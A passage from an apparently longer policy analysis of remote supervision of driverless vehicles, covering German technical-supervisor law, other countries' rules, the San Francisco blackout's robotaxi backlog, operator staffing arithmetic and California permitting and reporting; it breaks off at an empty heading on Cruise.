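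### Why Germany wanted a person at all

Germany created the role of technical supervisor largely to comply with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it. Relying on a 2018 resolution of the UN's road safety forum, the government argued that a driverless car would comply if a person could deactivate it, whether from inside the car or from any distance away.

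Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, doubted that the resolution went so far. The resolution recommends that automated systems allow safe deactivation, but it addresses its advice on taking control to "users", who are more likely to be people in the vehicle than staff in an office. Kleemann and Arzt thought the supervisor role might be a stopgap if countries agreed on something else, or a model for other countries if it worked well.

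Countries did agree to add Article 34bis to the Convention. It has been in force since July 2022 and treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied if the vehicle uses an automated system that complies with national rules. The treaty is therefore a much weaker argument for the supervisor than it was in 2021, and the case for keeping the role now rests mainly on what the supervisor adds to safety.

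### One blocked lane, step by step

The memorandum gives the example of an obstacle on a two-lane road with a solid centre line, which a driverless car may not cross on its own. The steps below combine the Act with the ordinance that fills in its details, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022).

1. The vehicle recognises that it can continue only by breaking traffic law. It brings itself to a minimal risk condition.
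2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres, such as crossing the line to pass the obstacle, and sends data about the scene.
3. The supervisor contacts anyone on board and secures the scene, if necessary with an emergency call.
4. The supervisor investigates what caused the stop and whether it was necessary, and documents the result.
5. The supervisor assesses the proposed manoeuvre. They must release it if the data allow them to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic safety.
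6. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre by itself.

If the camera picture has frozen, the supervisor cannot judge the situation and so has no duty to release the manoeuvre, and the car stays where it is. The government's bill originally required the supervisor to release a manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displayed it and the data permitted a judgement. Read literally, that included a manoeuvre the supervisor had just judged to be dangerous. Parliament later added the safety condition and the duty to assess the manoeuvre.

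According to the memorandum, the supervisor may approve a manoeuvre as permissible in the particular situation even though it would break a general rule. Its examples include driving past a traffic light stuck on red and continuing slowly from the hard shoulder to the next lay-by so that passengers can get out.

The supervisor's duties, as the German federal government defined them, exclude sudden problems that the vehicle must solve while driving. A supervisor is therefore never supposed to save a moving car from a collision. This is sensible because they may have been looking at another vehicle a second earlier.

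Kleemann and Arzt question whether the procedure is realistic if a car has to stop, switch on its hazard lights and submit a proposal every time it needs to cross a solid line to pass an obstacle. That could happen several times in one trip on a street full of badly parked delivery vans. Better software won't prevent these stops, because the law requires them. Germany could reduce the number of requests by letting driverless vehicles cross a solid line under defined conditions, which would give supervisors more time for cases that need judgement.

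### When the vehicle must refuse

Supervisors can also specify their own manoeuvre if the vehicle's design allows it, but section 1e(2) no. 5 requires the vehicle to stop instead of carrying out a dangerous one.

Suppose a supervisor draws a path round a broken-down lorry and overlooks a motorcyclist coming up from behind. The car is already stationary, so if it rejects the path, it mostly just has to stay where it is. If it is instead moving slowly towards a lay-by on the supervisor's instructions and rejects them, it has to stop in the safest place it can still reach.

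The wording covers a manoeuvre that the supervisor has "specified", and could be read to exclude one that the vehicle proposed and the supervisor released. Kleemann and Arzt assume that the vehicle has to recheck released manoeuvres too. That is the safer interpretation, because a cyclist may have arrived while the supervisor was looking at the pictures. The vehicle's general duty to avoid accidents leads to the same result.

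Either the supervisor or the car can therefore stop the journey, but the car can break a traffic rule only if both agree. The Act gives the supervisor no power to overrule the car's refusal, even a mistaken one. If the car mistakes a plastic bag for a child and won't move, someone may have to drive it manually or tow it away. This is a nuisance, but a supervisor would be most tempted to use an override when they were impatient and the car was right.

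The check helps least when the vehicle requests help because it cannot interpret the scene, as in the Austin school bus case.

### What the keeper, supervisor and manufacturer each have to do

Section 1f divides the continuing duties among three parties, and the AFGBV adds detail.

| Party | What it must notice | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper | Wear and defects, through regular checks | Maintain the vehicle; provide for compliance with rules that don't concern driving; ensure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks |
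| Technical supervisor | The vehicle's signals | Assess and release manoeuvres; deactivate the driving function when the vehicle indicates the need; respond to status signals; look after occupants and traffic after a stop |
| Manufacturer | Tampering with the vehicle, its electronics or its radio links | Assess risks; prove protection against attacks; declare that the vehicle meets the Act's requirements; offer training; report tampering at once |

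The keeper has the most daily work. Before operation starts each day, somebody must test-drive the vehicle and then check the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, sensors and other safety systems. The vehicle also needs a full inspection every 90 days. The keeper must provide the supervisor's rooms and computer systems as well. The government estimated in 2021 that commercial keepers would bear €10.5 million of the €10.8 million that the law would cost businesses each year.

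The keeper may arrange for passengers, the supervisor or someone else to comply with rules that don't concern driving, such as those on seat belts, loads and securing a broken-down vehicle. Kleemann and Arzt conclude that the legislature was thinking mainly of companies, because a private owner could hardly meet these obligations.

The bill had required the keeper to perform the supervisor's tasks, though the memorandum allowed the keeper to delegate them. The Act requires the keeper to ensure that somebody performs them. The Act's wording fits better because most keepers will be companies and only a natural person can be a supervisor.

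If the arrangements fail, the authorities act against the keeper or the manufacturer. The area authority must revoke its approval if the keeper can no longer guarantee that someone can deactivate the vehicle or release manoeuvres during operation. The Federal Motor Transport Authority must revoke the vehicle's operating permit if the vehicle no longer meets the technical requirements. An objection or lawsuit does not suspend either revocation, so the vehicles must stay off the road during the dispute. The supervisor's mistakes can lead to claims for damages against the supervisor and, usually, the keeper.

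### Who can be a supervisor

Under section 14 of the AFGBV, a supervisor must:

- have a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering;
- have completed the manufacturer's training for the vehicle;
- hold a driving licence for that class of vehicle;
- be reliable, which excludes anybody with more than three penalty points.

The authority sees the supervisor's criminal record certificate and driving records before it approves the operating area, and the keeper must report any change of supervisor immediately.

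With the keeper's consent, supervisors may use helpers who have at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, and the training must end with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. A helper who releases manoeuvres needs a driving licence but apparently no degree. The AFGBV mentions the licence separately, which would be unnecessary if helpers had to meet all the requirements for supervisors.

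An engineering degree is more useful for another of the supervisor's tasks, investigating why a vehicle stopped. The supervisor may not let the vehicle continue until they have done this. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must take over the driving manually until someone has permanently repaired the defect. If the stopped vehicle endangers or obstructs traffic, it must be removed first, and the supervisor investigates later using the stored data.

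This order of priorities is right, because a car blocking a junction should not have to wait for a diagnosis. But a vehicle that stopped because of a fault shouldn't resume driving itself just because the fault message has disappeared.

### What the keeper must record

Section 1g requires the keeper to store 13 kinds of data, including the vehicle's position and speed, its software version, the weather, the delay on the radio link, commands from outside, and the number and times of released manoeuvres. The keeper has to store them on four kinds of occasion:

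- the supervisor intervenes;
- there is a conflict, such as an accident or a near miss;
- the vehicle makes an unplanned lane change or swerves;
- operation is disrupted.

The purpose is to assess vehicles as well as to reconstruct crashes. The memorandum points out that a cluster of released manoeuvres can show how well a vehicle performs. A car that needs help at the same junction every morning has a problem there, even if the supervisors made the right decision each time.

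The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand the data together with the supervisor's name and qualifications. People with a claim after an accident can also ask the keeper for the data they need. Kleemann and Arzt objected that a keeper cannot store what the manufacturer's equipment doesn't make available. The current Act addresses this by requiring the manufacturer to equip the vehicle so that the keeper can comply.

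However, the records are stored only when an event triggers storage. If a car passes a cyclist too closely and does not detect this as a near miss, the pass may not be recorded.

### A fault that the vehicle does not notice

A bump could knock a side camera slightly out of position without the software detecting the change. The car would then begin to misjudge its distance from cyclists, while all its status signals looked normal.

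The Act requires the vehicle to recognise a fault that impairs its driving, and this vehicle has not done so. The manufacturer declared that the vehicle could recognise such faults, but the declaration doesn't protect the next cyclist, and it is doubtful whether any person has a duty to notice the fault during the trip.

The supervisor must release a manoeuvre or deactivate the driving function only when the vehicle indicates the need. The supervisor must also assess status signals, but this does not help when the signals are normal. The memorandum rules out a duty of constant monitoring and describes the task as an *Evidenzkontrolle*, roughly a check for what is evident.

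That word could support a wider duty. A passenger may call to report that the car almost hit two cyclists, or the supervisor may happen to see the near miss on a screen. The danger is then evident, and the supervisor can deactivate the car at any time.

The rest of the memorandum, however, suggests that the supervisor need not watch. It says suitable equipment must alert the supervisor when they need to act. Kleemann and Arzt similarly describe the check as one for when to deactivate the function or release a manoeuvre. Section 1b also supports this reading. It expressly obliges a Level 3 driver to act on obvious circumstances, but Parliament left that wording out when it wrote the supervisor's duties four years later.

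Still, it would be strange if a supervisor who must be ready at any time could ignore the passenger's call. A court would probably find, relying on general duties of care if necessary, that a supervisor who knows of a danger must act. It is much less likely to find that the supervisor should have looked for one. Kleemann and Arzt consider readiness "at any time" hard to define, and the Act does not specify what a supervisor should be doing when no vehicle has sent a request.

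The keeper might find the displaced camera at the next morning's check, after the car had driven with it for most of a day. A software error that appears only at certain junctions would probably also go unnoticed on the test drive. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle remains safe as its components age and must monitor its products in use. These duties make undetected faults rarer and shorter-lived, but faults can still go undetected between daily checks.

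The rules for testing are stricter. An experimental vehicle with a Level 4 function needs an on-site supervisor and constant monitoring. Once the vehicle has its approvals and enters regular operation, nobody has to monitor it.

The law has good reason not to require supervisors to watch. A person watching a car that almost never fails soon stops paying proper attention, and employing one person per car would remove much of the economic benefit of driverless vehicles. The law therefore relies on the vehicle's ability to diagnose itself. Germany could narrow the gap by copying the wording of section 1b, so that supervisors had to act on obvious signs of danger reported by passengers, the police or other road users. This would require a staffed telephone line, but supervisors would still not have to watch the vehicles or need extra screens.

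### What the industry wants, and what has changed

In February 2026 Bitkom, the digital industry's association, proposed a long list of amendments in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026). The most important for technical supervisors would let a company hold the role, with employees carrying out different tasks on its behalf. Bitkom cites the British plans for licensed operators as a model and argues that assigning the role to one natural person makes large fleets inefficient.

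The government insisted in 2021 that the supervisor be a natural person so that a company's internal organisation could not interfere with the supervisor's duties. The worry is reasonable, because in a control room with 30 employees everybody can easily assume that a colleague has dealt with a request. But a fleet that runs day and night needs shifts and specialists, and the AFGBV already allows helpers. Germany could make the company responsible for the service and still require it to name the person on duty for each vehicle at any moment.

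Bitkom also objects to the engineering degree requirement, because it considers a degree poor evidence that somebody can work safely with a particular driving system. The objection is reasonable for releasing manoeuvres. An experienced bus driver may be better than an aerospace engineer who rarely drives at judging whether it is safe to cross a solid line, but only the engineer meets the educational requirement. The objection is weaker for investigating technical faults, and the rule on helpers already softens the requirement.

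Bitkom also wants to drop the keeper's fixed 90-day inspection and let automated self-diagnosis replace the daily test drive, since modern vehicles continuously monitor their own software and sensors. This would save work at little risk for faults the vehicle can detect, but it would remove some of the few checks that don't rely on self-diagnosis, which are needed for faults like the displaced camera. A longer inspection interval might be justified once fleets have produced enough data, but some physical checks should remain.

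Bitkom also asks for tolerance of brief interruptions of the radio link and a softer duty to remove stopped vehicles. It argues that a car can stand safely at the roadside, as an ordinary broken-down car is allowed to. The AFGBV requires immediate removal only if the stopped vehicle endangers or obstructs traffic, so the disagreement is probably smaller than it sounds.

The legislature has so far not changed the supervisor's role. The government's bill of January 2026, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesregierung, 2026), modernised the terms for Level 3 and recognised EU type approvals for Level 4 vehicles, but left the supervisor's duties unchanged. Parliament passed it with amendments on 26 March (Bundestag, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher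 Vorschriften*, 2026). The Act and the AFGBV as amended in May still require the supervisor to be a natural person, and the AFGBV still requires the engineering qualification.

*Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026) points out that German law already allows robotaxis in principle, yet regular service has barely begun. This is increasing pressure for further change. *9 Jahre Testmodus* (Kellerhoff, 2026) reports that after nine years of trials with self-driving buses, the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, wants larger model regions to speed up the transition. Bernd Lange's *Rückenwind aus Niedersachsen* reports an initiative by Lower Saxony and Saarland with the same aim. Larger regions would let companies try supervising bigger fleets, but would not in themselves change who may supervise them.

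### Japan, Switzerland and France

Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 4 services, which it calls "specified automated operation", since April 2023. The permit holder must put a supervisor in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring post. A remote supervisor must watch whether the monitoring equipment is working and end the operation at once if it isn't. Germany requires the vehicle to detect a broken link, but does not expressly require the supervisor to watch for one. After a crash, the Japanese supervisor must alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene. The prefecture's public safety commission oversees the permit holder and can suspend or revoke the permit.

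Switzerland's ordinance on automated driving dates from December 2024 and took effect in March 2025. It requires an operator to monitor driverless vehicles from a control centre, so on paper the operator has more of a duty to notice problems than the operator's counterpart in Germany. The operator also helps when a vehicle cannot continue. The cantons approve the routes.

In 2021 France adopted rules for driverless passenger services on predefined routes or in predefined zones. An authorised person outside the vehicle can switch the system on or off, approve a manoeuvre it proposes, or order, change or interrupt one. These powers are somewhat broader than a German supervisor's. French law also makes the manufacturer criminally liable if its fault leads to an unintentional death or injury while the automated system is driving as intended.

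## Lost connections, slow answers and too few operators

A driverless car that asks for help may get none, because its connection is down or every operator is busy. The answer may also come too late, or from an operator who has misread the scene. A rule that prevents one of these failures can be useless against another. For example, requiring more operators doesn't help a car that has no signal.

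| Lapse | California DMV rules | German rules for Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No link | A process: backup network, constant monitoring, a plan for failures | A result: the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition |
| No free operator | A process: the company explains how it works out its staffing | A result: the keeper must ensure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks |
| Late answer | A number for emergency officials; only disclosure for the car's own requests | A result: the supervisor must be ready at any time |
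| False picture of the scene | A process: the company describes the data its assistants receive | A result: the supervisor need not release a manoeuvre they cannot judge |

Neither set of rules limits how long a stuck car may wait for an operator.

### When the link fails

Under the California DMV rules, a driverless car must have a communication link that lets it request and receive remote support and report its location and status. The manufacturer must certify that it continuously monitors both the car and the link, using a redundant network. It must also describe which staff deal with a stopped car and what the car can do if the link fails or deteriorates, but the rules don't require the car to stop when that happens.

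German law requires a car to stop if it loses its connection, and an inspector can easily test this by cutting the link and watching the car. But a mobile network failure across a city could stop a whole fleet at about the same time. California lets a company design its cars to drive on to a depot instead. That is reasonable while a car needs no help, but if it gets stuck on the way, it can't call anyone. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars are often designed to seek a minimal risk condition, typically at the roadside, if they cannot reach an assistant in time. This is close to the German rule, though California does not require it.

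California's redundant network helps only to the extent that it is independent of the main one. If the same blackout cuts power to both networks' masts, the second network provides little backup, and the rules do not mention power supplies.

### Thirty seconds and two minutes

California does set numbers for emergencies. Since 1 July 2026, the California DMV rules have required manufacturers of driverless vehicles under 10,001 pounds to certify that:

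- staff answer a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials within 30 seconds;
- an official near the car can reach staff within 30 seconds through a voice device;
- the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message.

Driverless lorries need the telephone line too, but the two-minute rule does not cover them.

The 30-second limit ends when somebody answers, even if the car has not moved. That person must have "situational awareness" of the car, a term the rules do not define, and the company must have staff who can immobilise the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. The two-minute limit likewise applies to the company's instruction, and the cars have no deadline for leaving the area.

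Neither limit covers requests for help from the car itself. For those requests, California requires the safety case to include a broad summary of response times, along with the average and maximum signal delay. According to Markey's office, average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst-case delay was 500 milliseconds. Response time matters far more than signal delay for a stationary car, but California requires less detail about it.

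The company also proposes its own staffing level, and the department has no minimum against which to judge it.

### When the operator misreads the scene

A car that gets no answer from a remote assistant usually stays stopped, but a wrong answer can set it moving. California requires the safety case to describe the data that assistants receive, such as camera feeds and vehicle speed, and how that data lets them understand the scene properly. This requirement does more to address poor camera views than mistakes assistants make when the view is good.

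Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its cars would not act on advice based on an outdated picture if the advice conflicted with reality. The Austin school bus case suggests that this safeguard helps little when the car cannot tell from its own sensors whether the advice is right.

A regulator could set a number here too. A company could regularly mix recorded scenes with known answers into its assistants' work and report how often the assistants answered wrongly, especially when the wrong answer would have sent a car forward.

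### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the reply before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog.

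The most detailed figures come from a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the Commission's definition of needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a page from the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure seems to count stops rather than cars.

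Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble at first. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise well above their usual volume, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. But SFMTA, the city's transport agency, received the most reports of problems between 6 and 8 p.m. The suspension evidently did not clear the streets, perhaps because cars returning to the depot also had to cross dark junctions.

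According to SFCTA, at least three cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the city's supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on this line.

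Early reports suggested lost connections as the cause instead. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the blackout had also knocked out mobile networks and discussed the danger of robotaxis losing contact with their remote staff. A post at Stanford CIS distinguished lost communications from overwhelmed assistants and called for emergency plans that cover both. Lost connections may have stranded some cars, but the overloaded telephone line makes Waymo's explanation more convincing.

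Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. That seems mostly right, although the software created the demand for remote operators by routinely requesting their help.

### What the regulators did

The Commission asked Waymo for the number and length of the stops. Waymo at first claimed that its data were confidential, then gave the number but no durations in a filing on 30 January. It also argued in the filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the Commission needed to address in its current rulemaking. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, covers topics such as exemptions, airports and the reinstatement of permits,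 but none of its headings concerns the blackout or staffing.

The DMV was already revising its rules when the blackout happened. Six days later, it said the new rules would require remote staff to "meet high standards for safety, accountability, and responsiveness", according to Awesome Capital's *California in talks with autonomous vehicle operators over emergency response plans* (2025). *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) links the 30-second limit to Assembly Bill 1777, which the legislature passed in 2024, so the limit was not a reaction to the blackout.

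The DMV's new reports would also omit more than 1,500 of the 1,593 stops, because the count of immobilisations leaves out cars that drive off by themselves. The Commission's two-minute definition is much better at revealing a shortage of operators.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. These changes should help in the next blackout, but after an earthquake the cars might send requests about rubble, crowds and closed roads instead. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

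### A queue with fifteen operators

Since the companies keep their request rates secret, the inputs below are illustrative. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars. Each asks for help 0.6 times an hour, or once every 100 minutes, and an operator takes one minute to deal with a request. The average number of busy operators is:

cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request / 60

= 1,000 × 0.6 × 1 / 60 = 10

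Ten operators would not be enough, because requests sometimes come in bunches and operators with no spare time would never catch up. With 15 on duty, the standard formula for telephone call centres predicts that about one request in ten has to wait, for 12 seconds on average, which the company could reasonably call excellent service.

The formula assumes that cars request help independently of one another, but a blackout makes many of them request it at once. Suppose each moving car now sends six requests an hour. The fleet would initially send about 6,000 requests an hour, and answering them all would take 100 operators. The 15 on duty can answer 900 an hour.

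The queue eventually levels off because waiting cars make no new requests. This happens when 850 cars are standing still and the 150 still moving together make only 900 requests an hour.

| | Ordinary day | Tenfold surge |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per moving car per hour | 0.6 | 6 |
| Operators needed to keep up | 10, plus a margin | 100, plus a margin |
| Operators on duty | 15 | 15 |
| Cars moving | About 990 | About 150 |
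| Time from request to driving on | About 1 minute | About 57 minutes |

In this example, more than half the fleet would be stationary after ten minutes, and about 800 cars would be after half an hour. Waymo took nearly an hour to suspend its service after the surge began, which would be far too late in the example. The real event was milder because many of Waymo's cars crossed dark junctions without trouble.

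Fifteen operators can cope only if demand rises by less than half. Sharing staff between cities helps, but not enough to cover a blackout in one of them. If three such fleets shared 45 operators and one city had a blackout, the operators would face about 7,200 requests an hour and could answer 2,700. Unless they gave some requests priority, cars in the other two cities would have to wait as well.

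Making cars request help less often costs less than employing 85 more people who aren't needed on an ordinary day. But those cars would then handle dark junctions without human help more often, so the company's choice affects safety as well as staffing.

### How many cars per person?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares the company's roughly 70 assistants on duty with a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The number being driven per assistant is lower, because some of the fleet is always parked or charging. Two weeks later, Waymo declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio of remote operators to its operating fleet.

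Cruise had more assistants per car. It told CNBC in November 2023 that it had roughly one for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that its cars were receiving help 2 to 4% of the time. At that rate, an assistant who was never idle could serve 25 to 50 cars, so Cruise had some spare capacity.

In a 2007 experiment, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight towards urgent targets. Those with 16 missiles performed significantly worse and understood the situation less well. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops markedly once people are busy more than about 70% of the time.

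The limit of 16 doesn't transfer to robotaxis, because the participants had to keep track of all their missiles, whereas a remote assistant handles one request and can then forget that car. The 70% figure may be more useful. In the queue example, the 15 operators are busy 67% of the time on an ordinary day and all the time in the surge. During the surge, they would probably give more wrong answers as well as late ones.

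### Fixed ratios or performance targets

In 2026, California's legislature considered a fixed ratio of remote staff to vehicles. An early version of Senate Bill 1246, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles at all times. Later amendments, described in a California Legislature analysis, eased this to one for every five. The bill became law on 30 September, but the final version may not include the ratio. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), operators must keep data on staffing and response times and give it to the state.

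A ratio of one to five would mean 200 operators for the fleet in the example. They could easily handle the tenfold surge, but on an ordinary day 190 of them would have nothing to do. Waymo would need 600 people on duty for its whole fleet instead of 70. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, calls the bill's mandates arbitrary and objects that they treat assistants and remote drivers alike. The second objection is hard to answer, because one person can't safely drive five cars at once but can advise far more than five on a normal day. Under a ratio, a company would also need just as many operators even if it built cars that needed less help.

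Its advantage is that an inspector can count the people in a control room before anything goes wrong. A performance target reveals a failure only afterwards, if at all. The amendments to the same bill included such a target, which required technicians to reach an incident within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time. Suppose a similar target required operators to answer 98% of cars' requests promptly each month. If the fleet in the example ran around the clock, it would make about 430,000 requests a month. In a six-hour surge, the operators would answer about 5,400 requests, nearly all of them late. Because those are little more than 1% of the month's total, the company would still meet its target in a month when its cars blocked the city.

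A company would find it much harder to meet a target for the worst hour by averaging it with quieter ones. The regulator could also make the company rehearse a surge before it expands its fleet, and require it to start taking cars off the road once waiting times pass a set limit. The company could still choose between more staff and better software. A fixed minimum number of staff still makes sense for the emergency telephone line, because better software cannot stop a fire crew from needing to call, and the crew should never have to compete with the cars for an operator.

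## The company that must answer to the regulator

When Waymo's cars stood waiting at San Francisco junctions where the traffic lights were out, the company, not its remote assistants, had to explain the delays to the state. Recent laws on driverless vehicles likewise make an identified organisation answer to the authorities for how a vehicle behaves, whether or not a person was supervising it at the time.

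Without such a rule, the authorities would have to work out who was responsible after every incident. The carmaker might blame the software developer, who might blame a sensor supplier or the contractor employing the remote assistants, and perhaps none of them could correct the whole fleet. In California, a manufacturer that outsources its remote assistance still answers for it, because the DMV's rules allow the department to suspend a permit over an act or omission by the manufacturer's "agents, employees, contractors, or designees".

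### Who answers in each country

| Organisation | What it must show before it starts | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| California: manufacturer | Test miles, a safety case, the means to pay damages | The permit, or the right to use certain roads, hours or numbers of cars |
| Germany: manufacturer | That the vehicle meets the Act's technical requirements | The vehicle's operating permit |
| Germany: keeper | A suitable operating area, with the staff and premises to run vehicles there | Approval of the area |
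| United Kingdom: authorised self-driving entity | That the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally; good repute, sound finances and competence | The authorisation; money, through fines |
| United Kingdom: licensed no-user-in-charge operator | Good repute, sound finances and competence | The licence; money, through fines |

In Britain, the self-driving entity will usually be the carmaker or the software developer. The operator runs journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is a user-in-charge, and one company can hold both roles. In California, "manufacturer" includes a company that installs automated driving technology in vehicles built by another company, so Waymo counts as the manufacturer of its converted Jaguars.

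Suppose a software update makes one robotaxi run a red light, and another robotaxi blocks a junction because nobody answers its request for help. In California the manufacturer is responsible for both. In Germany responsibility falls mainly on the manufacturer for the red light and on the keeper for the blocked junction, because the keeper must ensure that somebody performs the technical supervisor's tasks. Once the necessary regulations are in force, the British Act would make the self-driving entity responsible for the red light and the operator responsible for detecting and dealing with the blocked junction.

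The Californian arrangement is the simplest for a regulator. The German and British ones suit a market where taxi firms buy driverless cars from other companies, but they leave more room for dispute when a software fault and a slow operator both contribute to the same delay.

California's Vehicle Code defines the operator of an automated car as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody sits there, the person who causes the technology to engage. Under that definition alone, a passenger who taps "start ride" could be the operator. The California DMV rules avoid this by providing that a passenger may summon a car or enter a destination but does not engage the technology. Since a "person" in the Vehicle Code can be a company, the operator of a robotaxi is most naturally the company that runs it.

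The same rules define a *driver* as a natural person who controls the car when it is not in autonomous mode. A robotaxi driving itself therefore has an operator but no driver. Traffic tickets were written for drivers, so when police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to ticket.

### California's staged permits

California requires two stages of testing, first with a test driver and then without one. Each stage takes 50,000 miles for light vehicles, 500,000 for heavy ones, and 10,000 for vehicles with a top speed of 20 to 25 mph. For heavy vehicles, up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles can be driven outside California if the company supplies the same reports about them. Level 3 cars skip the driverless stage because they always have somebody in the driver's seat.

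The test miles must cover the whole operational design domain, so a company cannot test only on empty desert roads and then launch in Los Angeles. A company that wants to add a type of road, a new area or a new vehicle model, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, must apply again after further testing. For light vehicles, that means 25,000 more miles. Companies may not charge passengers during testing, which gives them a reason to move beyond it.

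According to a paper from the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and only six have permits to test without one.

The mileage requirement proves less than it seems to. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day reach 50,000 miles in 50 days. Suppose they have no crash at all in that time. A common statistical rule of thumb gives the highest crash rate that is still consistent with such a record, at 95% confidence:

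3 / miles driven = 3 / 50,000, or about one crash every 17,000 miles

Someone who drove 13,000 miles a year and crashed that often would have a crash about every 15 months. Deaths are far rarer, at roughly one for every 80 million miles Americans drive. A company would therefore need about 240 million miles without a death to show by mileage alone that its cars kill no more often than human drivers do.

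The stages are still useful because they expose serious faults while a test driver can correct them. But they can't establish that a car is safe enough to deploy, and California relies mostly on the safety case to do so.

### Safety cases and safety management systems

One claim in a Californian safety case might be that the car does not enter closed roadworks. The argument could be that its cameras recognise cones, its maps are updated with notices of closures, and the car stops if the cameras and maps conflict. The evidence would be test results for each part and for the whole. A good reviewer would ask what happens if a crew closed the lane ten minutes ago and a lorry has knocked over the cones.

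The state lists 14 subjects that the case must address, including remote operations, cybersecurity, behaviour after a crash and misuse by passengers. One is the company's safety management system, meaning the way it organises safety as continuing work. This has four parts:

- a policy with safety objectives;
- risk management, which means finding hazards and reducing them;
- assurance, which means checking that the measures work;
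- promotion, which covers training and communication among staff.

The company must also give examples of incidents it detected and explain how its system dealt with them. This requirement is sensible because a company that has documented a safety process but doesn't use it will have little to report. Waymo's backlog of requests during the blackout would make a good example. Waymo would have to show how it found the cause, what it changed, and how it tested whether the change would work in a different kind of surge.

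The 2026 UN instruments also require both. The approval authority or its technical service audits the safety management system to check whether the company can find and correct its own mistakes. The authority assesses the safety case alongside test results to judge whether this particular driving system is safe. Each check can catch problems the other misses, because a well-run company can still build a bad system, and a good system can deteriorate if the company stops looking after it.

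Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must report serious occurrences promptly and overall performance at intervals, so that the safety case can be checked against experience. If the safety case assumed one failed fallback per million miles and the fleet has five, the manufacturer must find out why and correct either the vehicles or the safety case. Without these reports, the authority would be relying on predictions made before launch.

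California's version has some weaknesses. The company submits a "comprehensive description" of its safety case, which need not be the whole case. For several of the 14 subjects, the rules list what a description "may" include, so a thin one could pass, although the contents are compulsory for remote operations and safety management. The department may consult outside experts but does not have to, and the rules do not require an independent auditor to examine the safety management system.

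Companies have reason not to exaggerate, because they must sign the plans and reports in a deployment application under penalty of perjury, and the department can later suspend the permit over misleading information.

### What companies must report

Companies with test permits send California most of their data monthly, and those with deployment permits send theirs quarterly. The reports cover miles driven, system failures that led a person to take over, and immobilisations. Test permit holders also report hard braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more.

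The report on an immobilisation must include how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, whether it was on railway tracks, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres. A regulator can use the last item to spot a fleet-wide problem that it would miss in separate reports.

When a test driver takes over because the system has failed, the company must report the takeover even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened otherwise. The company runs the simulation, so without this rule it could use the results to avoid reporting failures.

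California requires companies to send it a copy of the full crash report they file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. This duty continues to apply even if the federal government withdraws its own reporting order. The car must also preserve sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years.

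### What Cruise left out

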